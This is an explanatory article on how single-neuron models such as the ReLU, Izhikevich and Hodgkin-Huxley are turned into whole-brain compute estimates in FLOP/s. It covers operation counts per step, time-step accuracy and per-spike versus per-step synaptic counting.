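# How single-neuron models are converted into brain compute estimates

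## Neuron models, FLOP and the form of a brain compute estimate

A brain compute estimate is a figure for the computing power a machine would need to match a human brain, usually given in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Most estimates start from a mathematical model of a single nerve cell, or neuron. Researchers choose a model, count the arithmetic needed to run it, and multiply by the number of neurons in the brain or the number of connections between them. Other methods include scaling up from the retina and reasoning from the brain's energy supply.

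The estimate depends heavily on which neuron model is used. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated the compute needed for 100 billion neurons using several models. The simplest to compute was the ReLU, a unit from artificial neural networks that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Modeling each neuron as a ReLU gives about 1e13 FLOP/s for the brain (1e13 is a 1 followed by 13 zeros). Modeling each one with a deep neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues had trained to imitate a single cortical cell gives about 1e21 FLOP/s. Both estimates assume the same number of neurons, so the 100-million-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of neuron model. In 2020, a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could provide about ten times the lower figure, while the higher figure would have required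 about 2,500 copies of Fugaku, a billion-dollar supercomputer (author's calculation from Carlsmith's hardware figures).

### The neuron

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which most estimates round to 1e11. A typical neuron has a cell body, a set of branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. An axon splits at its end and meets other neurons, usually on their dendrites, at junctions called synapses. Each neuron has about 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the brain has 1e14 to 1e15.

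The signals are electrical along the cell and mostly chemical between cells. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms, such as sodium and potassium, different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Proteins called ion channels open to let these atoms through. If the membrane voltage reaches a threshold, a particular set of channels opens and the voltage jumps briefly, which is called a spike. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of a chemical that opens channels in the receiving neuron and raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of this change as one number, the synaptic weight. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

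For counting arithmetic operations, a neuron model is a rule that turns incoming spikes into outgoing ones. The simplest rule adds up the weights of the synapses that have just received a spike and checks the sum against a threshold. In real dendrites, however, voltage varies along the branches, and channels in the branches can produce local spikes, so two inputs that land close together may have an effect that differs from the sum of their weights. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires. Weights also change with experience, so a model that learns needs additional operations to update them.

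### FLOP and FLOP/s

A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Many neural-network calculations consist of a multiplication followed by an addition. This pair is called a multiply-accumulate and counts as two FLOP.

FLOP is an amount of computation and FLOP/s is a rate. Simulating one millisecond of a neuron's activity takes some number of FLOP, and simulating the neuron in real time means doing that much computation a thousand times a second. Older papers use "FLOPS" for both. The main table of processing demands in Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*, has a column for "FLOPS per entity", which is a quantity, and another for total demand in "FLOPS", which is a rate. The ambiguity matters because anyone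 who mistakes FLOP per millisecond for FLOP per second will get an estimate 1,000 times too low.

A figure in FLOP/s also does not translate directly into a particular machine, because it leaves out memory, data transfer and numerical precision. Carlsmith assumed that memory capacity and data transfer speed would be sufficient for the arithmetic, but they may not be. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, identify memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, ahead of raw processing power. The precision required also varies. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be adequate for the effect of a spike at a synapse.

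### The general formula

Nearly every estimate that starts from a neuron model has the same form:

> total FLOP/s = number of units × FLOP per update × updates per second

The unit may be a neuron, a synapse or a compartment, which is a piece of a neuron that has a single voltage in the model. Some published figures fit the formula as follows.

| Unit and source | Number of units | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Total FLOP/s |
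|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron as a ReLU (Carlsmith) | 1e11 | 1 | 100 | 1e13 |
| Neuron as a deep network (Carlsmith) | 1e11 | 1e7 | 1,000 | 1e21 |
| Synapse, simplest model (Carlsmith) | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1e13 to 1e15 |
| Connection between groups of neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 1e13 | 1 | 100 | 1e15 |

The first two rows differ mainly in the arithmetic needed per update. The deep network needs 1e7 times as much, and it updates ten times as often (author's calculation). Modeling compartments would instead increase the number of units. At 10,000 compartments per neuron, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate has 1e15 of them.

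"Updates per second" can be counted in two ways. In the two neuron rows, it is the number of time steps per second, and the model runs at every step whether or not anything has happened. In the synapse row, it is the number of spikes arriving per second, so a synapse requires no computation when no spikes arrive.

A full estimate usually applies the formula several times and adds the results. Carlsmith uses separate terms for events at synapses, for determining whether each neuron fires, for learning, and for everything else, such as chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse. When the terms differ by orders of magnitude, the total is roughly equal to the largest, and refining the others barely changes it.

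### The FLOP multiplier

The FLOP multiplier is the FLOP/s of a more detailed neuron model divided by the FLOP/s of a stated simpler baseline. The baseline must be stated because the same model has a different multiplier against each one. On Carlsmith's figures, the deep network requires 1e8 times the FLOP/s of a ReLU, 1e6 times that of a simple spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich, and 1e4 times that of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which computes a neuron's voltage from equations for its ion channels (author's calculations).

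A multiplier is valid only for the baseline it was defined against. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does. Applying the multiplier of 1e8 "for realistic neurons" to that figure would give 1e23 FLOP/s, a hundred times the compute needed to run the deep network for every neuron in the brain (author's calculation). This would be a mistake because the multiplier applies to a count of ReLUs, which 1e15 is not. A similar caution applies to a footnote in which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a many-compartment neuron needs 3 to 4 orders of magnitude more compute than a simple one. Their baseline is the same set of equations run once, for the cell body alone, so the multiplier is little more than the number of compartments.

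### Five levels of neuron model

*Modeling Single-Neuron Dynamics and Computations* (Herz, Gollisch and colleagues, 2006), a review in *Science*, is the usual reference for classifying single-neuron models. It distinguishes five levels, from the most detailed to the most abstract.

- Level I, detailed compartmental models, reconstruct the neuron's actual shape and divide it into electrically coupled compartments, more than 1,000 of them for a complex dendritic tree.
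- Level II, reduced compartmental models, keep only one or a few compartments for the dendrites, enough to study how dendrites and cell body interact.
- Level III, single-compartment models, drop the neuron's shape altogether and follow the currents that drive one voltage, with the Hodgkin-Huxley model as the prototype.
- Level IV, cascade models, replace the biophysics with a chain of mathematical steps, typically a linear filter followed by a nonlinear function, whose output is a firing rate.
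- Level V, black-box models, ignore mechanism and record only the probability of each response given each stimulus.

Level III includes a wide range of models. *What Is the Most Realistic Single-Compartment Model of Spike Initiation?* (Brette 2015) classifies models from Hodgkin-Huxley down to integrate-and-fire, which just accumulates input until it crosses a threshold, as single-compartment. The numbering may be confusing because Sandberg and Bostrom use a separate scale that runs in the opposite direction, from coarse modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11.

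The five levels rank neuron models by biological detail, with level I the most detailed, but the compute a model needs is only loosely related to its level. The ReLU is a simplified relative of the level IV models. The Beniaguev network is also abstract, since it contains no membrane or ion channels, but it needs 10,000 times as much compute as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron because it imitates a level I model of a cell.

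Herz and colleagues thought the right level depends on what the model is for, and they did not rank the levels by merit. For a compute estimate, the choice depends on what the machine is supposed to match.

### Two targets

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, where a task is a relation between inputs and outputs. One example was reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. How the machine does the task is irrelevant, and so is whether it is conscious. Carlsmith wrote the report because Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know when AI systems might match human abilities. A colleague, Ajeya Cotra, was using brain-based figures to estimate when it would be feasible to train such systems.

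Sandberg and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had a more demanding target. Their roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop on whether one could scan a particular brain and run a faithful software copy of it. They define a simulation as reproducing a system's outward results, and an emulation as also reproducing its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description. A footnote gives the formal version, in which a system has a state x that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I and produces the output g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance, from nearly the same starting state. It is an emulation if its rule is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No chaotic system could pass this test for long, because tiny initial differences keep growing, and the brain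 is very plausibly chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allow a softer version in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues, who surveyed the field again in 2025, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably make something up, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, some for basic neuroscience and others to test treatments or find a route to AI that resembles human minds.

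The FLOP estimate for a neuron depends on whether the goal is to match its task performance or to emulate how it works. For example, one locust neuron tracks approaching objects and, according to experiments reviewed by Herz and colleagues, multiplies an object's apparent size x by its angular velocity y. It seems to do this by summing the logarithms of the two quantities in its dendrite and then exponentiating the sum through its output curve, since exp(log x + log y) = xy. Matching the neuron's task performance takes one multiplication, or 1 FLOP. Emulating it takes two logarithms, an addition and an exponential, or about 31 FLOP if each logarithm or exponential takes ten (author's calculation). This emulation is still coarse and does not model the cell's membrane.

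Carlsmith argues for modelling neurons, even though only outputs matter, because what happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only through the signals the cell sends to others. A model that copies the signalling of every relevant cell should therefore match that performance. On this view, the Beniaguev network is a reasonable stand-in for a neuron. Whether a brain built from such networks would also be an emulation depends on the level of description, since it would preserve the signals between neurons but discard everything that happens inside them.

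### Enough is not the same as the minimum

Neither target yields the smallest number of FLOP/s that would work. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge across a river when the only one you know of contains 100,000 bricks. You can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you have learned very little about how few would do. If the known bridge is made of steel, it is not even clear what its "equivalent" in bricks would mean, and Carlsmith has the same doubt about the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, expected that some tasks occupy most of the brain and that the brain performs them at close to maximum efficiency. For those tasks the estimate would be close to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the idea.

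A budget of 1e13 FLOP/s is enough only if a ReLU captures everything that matters about a neuron and somebody can write or train the software to run on it. If the ReLU misses something important, 1e13 is too low, and the error would not show up in the multiplication. 1e21 is not an upper limit either, since one can always add biological detail. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulation attempts to need finer detail than later ones, because at first nobody will know which parts can safely be left out. The first working emulation may well need far more compute than its successors.

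## What one point neuron costs to simulate

Point neuron is another name for a single-compartment model. The most widely reused figures for the compute needed to simulate one come from Izhikevich (2004). *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* compares eleven models by how many of 20 firing behaviours of real neurons they can reproduce, and by how many floating-point operations they need per simulated millisecond. Later works often repeat the operation counts without recounting them. For example, *Developing a supervised training algorithm for limited precision feed-forward spiking neural networks* (2011) uses them to rule out the Hodgkin-Huxley model for large networks. Carlsmith's figures for the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models, 1e4 and 1e6 FLOP/s per neuron, match Izhikevich's when rounded to the nearest power of ten.

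The comparison assumes that every model uses the forward Euler method, the simplest way to solve such equations on a computer. At each time step, the program calculates each variable's rate of change, multiplies it by the step length, and adds the result to the variable. Izhikevich chose a step length for each model that gave what he considered reasonable accuracy.

| Model | FLOP per step | Time step | FLOP per simulated ms | FLOP/s per neuron (author's conversion) |
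|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 ms | 5 | 5e3 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13 | 1.3e4 |
| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 18 | 0.25 ms | 72 | 7.2e4 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,200 | 1.2e6 |

The first two models reset the voltage by a rule after each spike, so they can be simulated with long time steps. FitzHugh-Nagumo, a two-variable relative of Hodgkin-Huxley, has no reset. As with Hodgkin-Huxley, simulating it means computing the rise and fall of every spike, which requires shorter steps.

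### Counting the operations in the simple models

One step of the integrate-and-fire model has the form v ← v + (I + a − bv), where v is the voltage, I is the input current, and a and b are constants. This takes one multiplication and three additions or subtractions. Izhikevich also counts the comparison of v with the threshold, for a total of five operations.

His own model has two equations and a reset rule:

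> dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I
>
> du/dt = a(bv − u)
>
> if v ≥ 30, then v ← c and u ← u + d

Voltage is in millivolts and time in milliseconds. The second variable, u, stands for the slower channel activity that pulls the voltage back down. The constants a, b, c and d determine the type of neuron modeled. Izhikevich gives the total of 13 without a breakdown, but the breakdown is easy to reconstruct for a step of 1 ms (author's calculation).

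| Part of the update | Multiplications | Additions and subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 × v × v | 2 | 0 |
| 5 × v | 1 | 0 |
| Combining the five terms | 0 | 4 |
| Adding the result to v | 0 | 1 |
| a × (b × v − u) | 2 | 1 |
| Adding the result to u | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The total is 12, and the comparison with 30 makes 13. The reset adds one more operation, but only when the neuron spikes.

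Other ways of counting give slightly different totals, but the differences are too small to matter for a brain estimate. Writing the first two terms as (0.04v + 5)v saves a multiplication, while a step other than 1 ms adds one or two. Loyola-Jara, Fernández-Rodríguez and Baladron (2026), in *Evolving spiking neural networks*, put a typical update at about 7 FLOP for integrate-and-fire and 16 for the Izhikevich model, excluding the comparison and reset. Their equations have a separate term for synaptic input. Adding that term to the count above, and multiplying by the step length in both equations, raises the total from 12 to 15 (author's calculation).

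### Counting the operations in Hodgkin-Huxley

The Hodgkin-Huxley model follows three currents through the membrane: potassium, sodium and a small leak. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017), in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, give the equations, which can be rearranged as:

> C dV/dt = I − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gL (V − EL)
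>
> dn/dt = αn (1 − n) − βn n, and likewise for m and h

C is the membrane's capacitance, each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current is zero. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each gate has an opening rate α and a closing rate β that both depend on the voltage. All six rates contain an exponential. For example, βn = 0.125 exp(−V/80).

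Izhikevich gives 120 operations per 0.1 ms step, assuming that each exponential takes ten. A direct count comes very close (author's calculation).

| Part of the update | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Six exponentials at 10 each | 60 |
| Other arithmetic in the six rates | 22 |
| Updating n, m and h | 18 |
| Updating V | 18 |
| Total | 118 |

Half of the total depends on how many FLOP are counted for an exponential, which is a convention. Computers generally compute an exponential from simpler operations, and the number needed depends on the hardware and the precision. The step would take 64 FLOP at one FLOP per exponential and 178 at 20. A simulated millisecond would therefore take between 640 and 1,780 FLOP, a range of less than a factor of three (author's calculation).

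In *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) assign a weight to each type of operation. Additions, subtractions and multiplications count as 1, divisions and square roots as 4, and exponentials as 10. The complementary error function, which appears in some models of neuron populations, counts as 20. Bossard et al. call the results "FLOP-equivalents" and stress that the weights do not represent running times on real hardware. The Hodgkin-Huxley rates contain three divisions, so these weights raise the count above from 118 to 127 (author's calculation).

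A program can also avoid the exponentials by calculating the six rates in advance and looking them up in a table, as Hodgkin and Huxley themselves suggested. This would remove up to 82 of the 118 operations, or about 70% (author's calculation). When Valadez-Godínez and colleagues tried it, with one table entry per millivolt, processor time fell by only about 26% in a typical run (author's calculation from their timings). A lookup takes time but adds no FLOPs. Their programs were also written in Python, where the overhead of each instruction can take longer than the arithmetic.

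### How the time step compounds the cost

By Izhikevich's figures, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes about 92 times as much compute to simulate as an Izhikevich neuron, because its equations take about 9 times as much compute per time step and its shorter time step requires 10 times as many steps.

Bossard and colleagues make the same point with four models. Hodgkin-Huxley needs 120 FLOP per step and integrate-and-fire needs 5, a ratio of 24, but the ratio per simulated second is 240 because Hodgkin-Huxley takes ten times as many steps. The effect is even clearer for the adaptive exponential (AdEx) and Izhikevich models, which are similar in complexity, with two variables each. AdEx needs 28 FLOP per step and Izhikevich needs 13. But AdEx runs at a step of 0.1 ms, so it needs 2.8e5 FLOP/s per neuron, 22 times as much as Izhikevich at 1 ms.

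Bossard and colleagues' table gives the same 5, 13 and 120 as Izhikevich, but they chose the time steps to reproduce the historical counts, so the match is not independent support for his numbers. They describe the table as one numerical scenario, and it does not compare the models at equal accuracy.

### Comparing the models at equal accuracy

Skocik and Long (2014) made that comparison in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*. They simulated the integrate-and-fire, Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models in regular spiking, where a neuron fires steadily, using three numerical methods for each. For each combination, they worked out how short the time step had to be for an accurate solution and how many computations the simulation then needed. Integrate-and-fire still needed the fewest. The other two needed similar numbers, so the 92-fold gap between them essentially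 disappeared.

Valadez-Godínez and colleagues extended this work by measuring processor time instead of FLOP. They tested time steps of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 ms at three firing rates, and compared each run with a very fine reference simulation of the same model. The best setting for the Izhikevich model was a 0.01 ms step with the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the equations four times per step. The Hodgkin-Huxley model usually did best with forward Euler at the same step. At the settings they chose, the Hodgkin-Huxley model took only 24% to 40% more processor time than the Izhikevich model.

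The Izhikevich model needs such short steps because of its reset. Suppose v is −20, u is −10 and I is 10. The voltage is rising at 76 mV per millisecond, so a 1 ms Euler step takes it from −20 to 56, well past the reset point of 30. An exact solution with u held fixed would reach 30 after about 0.3 ms, so the simulated reset comes about 0.7 ms late (author's calculation). The value of u at the reset is also wrong, which affects the timing of the next spike. Hodgkin-Huxley has no reset, so it avoids this kind of error.

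The errors accumulate quickly. In a 100 ms run in which the reference simulation fired 11 spikes, the Izhikevich model fired 9 with 1 ms Euler steps. With Runge-Kutta at the same step it fired 4, so a better method does not make up for a step that is too long. Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 for Hodgkin-Huxley may also be too low. It assumes forward Euler at 0.1 ms, a combination for which Valadez-Godínez and colleagues give no results. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the method becomes unstable at that step.

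With these settings, a Runge-Kutta step of the Izhikevich model takes about 65 FLOP, including the comparison (author's calculation).

| Model and method | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, forward Euler | 1 ms | 1.3e4 |
| Izhikevich, Runge-Kutta | 0.1 ms | 6.5e5 |
| Izhikevich, Runge-Kutta | 0.01 ms | 6.5e6 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, forward Euler | 0.1 ms | 1.2e6 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, forward Euler | 0.01 ms | 1.2e7 |

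At the 0.01 ms step, the gap in compute between the two models narrows to less than a factor of two, because compute rises 500-fold for the Izhikevich model but only tenfold for Hodgkin-Huxley. A brain compute estimate based on this accuracy would therefore be higher with either model.

How far the gap closes depends on the accuracy required. Valadez-Godínez and colleagues chose the best setting using a score that combines processor time, spike timing and voltage error. Processor time has the largest weight, but they measure it relative to the slowest simulation, so every setting with a step of 0.01 ms or more scores close to the maximum on it, and accuracy determines which setting scores best. With Runge-Kutta at 0.1 ms, the Izhikevich model matched every spike in the 100 ms run to within 2 ms and took about one-fourteenth of the processor time of Hodgkin-Huxley at 0.01 ms (author's calculation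 from their timings). However, averaged over all the run lengths and firing rates, it scored lower at 0.1 ms than at 0.01 ms.

In a later study, Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) found that the Izhikevich model required the most computation of all, reversing the order in their 2017 results. It is therefore unclear which of the two models needs less computation at equal accuracy, but a 92-fold difference looks much too large.

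Better solvers can also reduce the computation needed to simulate Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. *Design Fast Algorithms For Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Networks* (2021) reports maximum speedups of 8 and 10 times from two such methods. Other solvers vary the time step, shortening it when the voltage changes quickly. In tests with such a solver for *NeuroML-DB*, a database of neuron models, the number of steps per simulated second grew roughly linearly with the number of spikes. The computation a neuron requires then depends on its firing rate, so the database compares models at an assumed 10 spikes per second.

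### Does a brain estimate need accurate solutions?

These studies measure how closely a simulation follows the model's differential equations, not how closely it follows a real neuron. If the goal is only to match what the brain can do, one could treat the 1 ms update rule itself as the neuron model. If a network of such units could perform the brain's tasks, the rule's errors relative to the equations would not matter, and 1.3e4 FLOP/s per neuron could still be enough.

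That defence is weaker if the goal is emulation, or if someone has fitted the model's constants to recordings by solving the equations accurately. *Critical synchronization and 1/f noise in inhibitory/excitatory rich-club neural networks* describes how Pauli and colleagues reduced the step from 1 ms to 0.1 ms in a network of Izhikevich neurons. The network's dynamics changed, and they had to increase the synaptic weights to recover similar overall activity. The original Izhikevich model used steps of 0.5 and 1 ms, so its parameters may be partly tuned to the errors of those steps.

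### What the 20 firing patterns show

Izhikevich argued for his model on the grounds that it produces a wide range of behaviours and takes little compute. The 20 behaviours include firing steadily, firing in bursts, slowing down under constant input, and firing a spike after inhibition ends. Izhikevich reproduced all 20 by choosing suitable values of a, b, c and d. Integrate-and-fire reproduces only a few, and he thought there was no excuse for using it in simulations unless one wanted to prove mathematical results. Replacing its linear voltage term with a quadratic one raises the compute to only 7 FLOP per millisecond and adds some behaviours, such as a delay before the spike, but the model still has only one variable and so cannot produce bursts.

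According to Izhikevich, the Hodgkin-Huxley model can also produce all 20 behaviours with the right parameters. Some cells in his comparison table are empty because he did not find suitable parameters in a reasonable time, so an empty cell does not mean that the model cannot produce the behaviour.

Reproducing the 20 patterns is a fairly weak test of whether a model can stand in for a neuron. Izhikevich defined them by responses to simple pulses of current, whereas a neuron in the brain receives thousands of irregular synaptic inputs. Each pattern has its own parameter setting, and no neuron could show all 20 at once because some are mutually exclusive. A model can also produce the right kind of pattern while getting the times of individual spikes wrong. The patterns also don't test how a neuron combines inputs on different dendrites, or how it learns.

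There is some evidence that the richer behaviour helps with tasks. Loyola-Jara and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to build small networks from either integrate-and-fire or Izhikevich neurons. At balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best Izhikevich networks scored an average of 499.9 out of 500. Integrate-and-fire networks with the same input coding averaged 120, and their best average with any coding was 289. Izhikevich networks were also more accurate at classifying flowers, wines and breast tumours. The two types did about equally well on a task with a two-link swinging arm. By the researchers' count, an Izhikevich neuron needs a little over twice as much computation per step, which seems worthwhile here.

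However, the experiments did not compare networks with equal FLOP budgets, and Loyola-Jara and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for other training methods. A larger integrate-and-fire network, or one trained differently, might do as well.

### Synapses, dendrites and memory

Izhikevich's counts exclude the work of calculating the input current I, which a network simulation has to compute from arriving spikes. Bossard and colleagues allow 2 FLOP for each spike delivered to a synapse and assume that neurons fire 5 times a second, so each synapse adds 10 FLOP/s. At that rate, an integrate-and-fire neuron with more than 500 synapses needs more compute for its synapses than for the neuron itself. The threshold is 1,300 synapses for the Izhikevich model and 120,000 for Hodgkin-Huxley (author's calculations). With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, synapses will often account for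 most of the compute in an Izhikevich network, but they add less than a tenth to the compute for a Hodgkin-Huxley one.

This assumes that the program does synaptic work only when a spike arrives. Real synaptic currents fade over several milliseconds, and modelling this takes further updates. In one simple scheme, Bossard and colleagues add about 8 FLOP per neuron per step for two conductances, one excitatory and one inhibitory. That would raise integrate-and-fire from 5 to 13 FLOP per step but would hardly affect Hodgkin-Huxley. Changes in synaptic strength and transmission delays would require extra computation.

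None of the four models includes dendrites. The 1.2e6 FLOP/s for Hodgkin-Huxley is for a single compartment, while detailed models solve similar equations in every compartment, often with more channel types.

The counts also leave out data movement. Bossard and colleagues estimate it by assuming that a program reads and writes every variable once per step, moving 8 bytes each time. Integrate-and-fire then moves 16 bytes for 5 FLOP, and Hodgkin-Huxley moves 64 bytes for 120 FLOP. Delivering one spike to a synapse moves about 32 bytes for 2 FLOP. The simpler the neuron model, the more its running time is likely to depend on memory rather than arithmetic. However, the estimate does not account for fast on-chip memory, and Bossard and colleagues warn that it cannot show whether memory or arithmetic would limit a particular machine.

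A large simulation gives a sense of the possible gap between a model's FLOP count and the computing capacity it takes up. A model of one human brain hemisphere by Pronold and colleagues, with millions of neurons and billions of synapses, took about 200 core-hours to produce 10 seconds of activity. Suppose it had 1e7 neurons at 5e4 FLOP/s each, the figure for integrate-and-fire with 0.1 ms steps, and 1e10 synapses at 10 FLOP/s each. It would then need 6e11 FLOP per simulated second. If each core can do 1e10 FLOP/s, the machine could have done about 7e14 FLOP in the time it took to simulate one second, roughly a thousand times as much (author's calculation). The inputs are rough, but most of the running time probably went on work that a FLOP count ignores, such as fetching synaptic data and passing spikes between processors.

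## Counting per spike or per time step

An event-driven program does arithmetic at a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas a clock-driven program recalculates every synapse at every time step. The figure of 10 FLOP/s per synapse assumes an event-driven program.

Whether operations are counted per spike or per time step can change a total more than the choice of neuron model does. For a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, counting 1 FLOP per synaptic event gives 1e2 to 1e4 FLOP/s. Updating 10,000 synapses every millisecond, at 1 FLOP per update, takes 1e7 FLOP/s. The table gives the synaptic FLOP/s for a wider range of cases (author's calculations).

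| When the program updates a synapse | Neuron with 1e3 synapses | Neuron with 1e4 synapses | 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each spike, 0.1 Hz | 1e2 | 1e3 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| At each spike, 1 Hz | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e14 to 1e15 |
| At each spike, 10 Hz | 1e4 | 1e5 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| At each spike, 100 Hz | 1e5 | 1e6 | 1e16 to 1e17 |
| Every 1 ms | 1e6 | 1e7 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Every 0.1 ms | 1e7 | 1e8 | 1e18 to 1e19 |

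Updating synapses every 1 ms takes 1,000 times as much arithmetic as updating the same synapses only when a spike arrives, if spikes arrive at 1 Hz, and 10,000 times as much at 0.1 Hz. Switching from Izhikevich's model to Hodgkin-Huxley multiplies the compute by only 92, according to Izhikevich's figures.

A program can run the same model by updating each synapse only when a spike arrives or at every time step. In the simplest model of a synapse, an arriving spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. If no spike arrives, the synapse adds zero, so when a program updates at every time step, nearly all of its synaptic operations add zero. Carlsmith leaves these operations out of the count and calls this the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Ordinary AI hardware often multiplies and adds the zeros anyway, but Carlsmith regards that as an engineering problem that new chips could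 solve.

The assumption fails if something at the synapse has to change between spikes. Fading synaptic currents are not necessarily a problem, because inputs that fade at the same speed can share one variable per neuron, but learning may be one. Under Hebbian rules, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and Carlsmith estimates that each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. For the whole brain, that is 3e13 to 5e15 FLOP/s if synapses update once per synaptic event, but 3e17 to 5e18 FLOP/s if they update every millisecond (author's calculation).

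### How often neurons fire

An event-driven total is proportional to the average firing rate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz. These rates may overstate the average, because recording methods tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

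The brain's limited energy supply provides a separate check on firing rates, because each spike lets ions through the membrane and pumping them back takes energy. Carlsmith reports that Lennie (2003) used this reasoning to estimate an average rate of 0.16 Hz in the cortex. Even with parameters that all tended to understate the energy used by spikes, the estimate rose only to 0.94 Hz. An average of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body consumes.

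AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, combined several kinds of evidence into a best guess of 0.1 to 2 Hz. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy estimates and uses 0.1 to 1 Hz. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that means 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. The top of this range combines the most synapses with the highest rate, and Carlsmith notes that the brain may not have enough energy for both. Several experts he consulted used rates up to 10 Hz, which he thinks is possible, although Lennie's estimate would have to be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

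Many older estimates used firing rates of 10 or 100 Hz. Merkle (1989) multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 Hz to get 1e16 operations per second. Bostrom (1998) multiplied 5e14 synapses by 100 Hz and 5 bits per signal to get about 1e17. At 1 Hz, the same calculations would give 1e15 and 2.5e15 (author's calculation). The lower rate therefore reduces these estimates by one or two orders of magnitude, even though the assumed arithmetic at a synapse stays the same.

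Bossard and colleagues also assume a firing rate of 5 Hz, well above Lennie's estimate. At 1 Hz, an Izhikevich neuron would need more than 6,500 synapses, instead of 1,300 at 5 Hz, before the synapses took more compute than the neuron itself (author's calculation), so in many neurons they would no longer take most of the compute.

### How much arithmetic an event needs

Carlsmith budgets 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event. The low figure is the single addition described above. Artificial neural networks also multiply each input by a weight, because their inputs are numbers that roughly correspond to firing rates. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so there is nothing to multiply the weight by. It takes several spikes to convey a rate, so even the two operations of an artificial network would correspond to fewer than 2 FLOP per spike.

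The high figure allows for processes that a single addition ignores. One is randomness, since a synapse often releases no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Paul Christiano expected that drawing a suitable random number to model this would take little compute. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it was an open question whether the brain uses this randomness in more complicated ways.

Timing can also add to the count, because the channels at a synapse take a while to open and close. Sarpeshkar (2010) treats each synapse as a filter that turns a spike into a response lasting about 20 ms, and allows 40 FLOP per event for this. Carlsmith was unsure what calculation Sarpeshkar had in mind, and two of the experts he consulted thought these dynamics could easily be summarised or left out. Carlsmith chose 100 FLOP, which is not a measured value, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 with some room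 to spare.

Multiplying the range for the number of synaptic events per second by the range for FLOPs per event gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain's synapses. Each range accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between the low and high estimates.

### The simulation formulas

A full simulation also has to update the neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom give two formulas, which they take from Brette and colleagues (2007), for the computation needed per second of simulated time:

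> clock-driven: cU × N / dt + cP × F × N × p
>
> event-driven: (cU + cS + cQ) × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, p the number of synapses per neuron, F the average firing rate and dt the time step. Each c is the compute needed for one operation of a particular kind.

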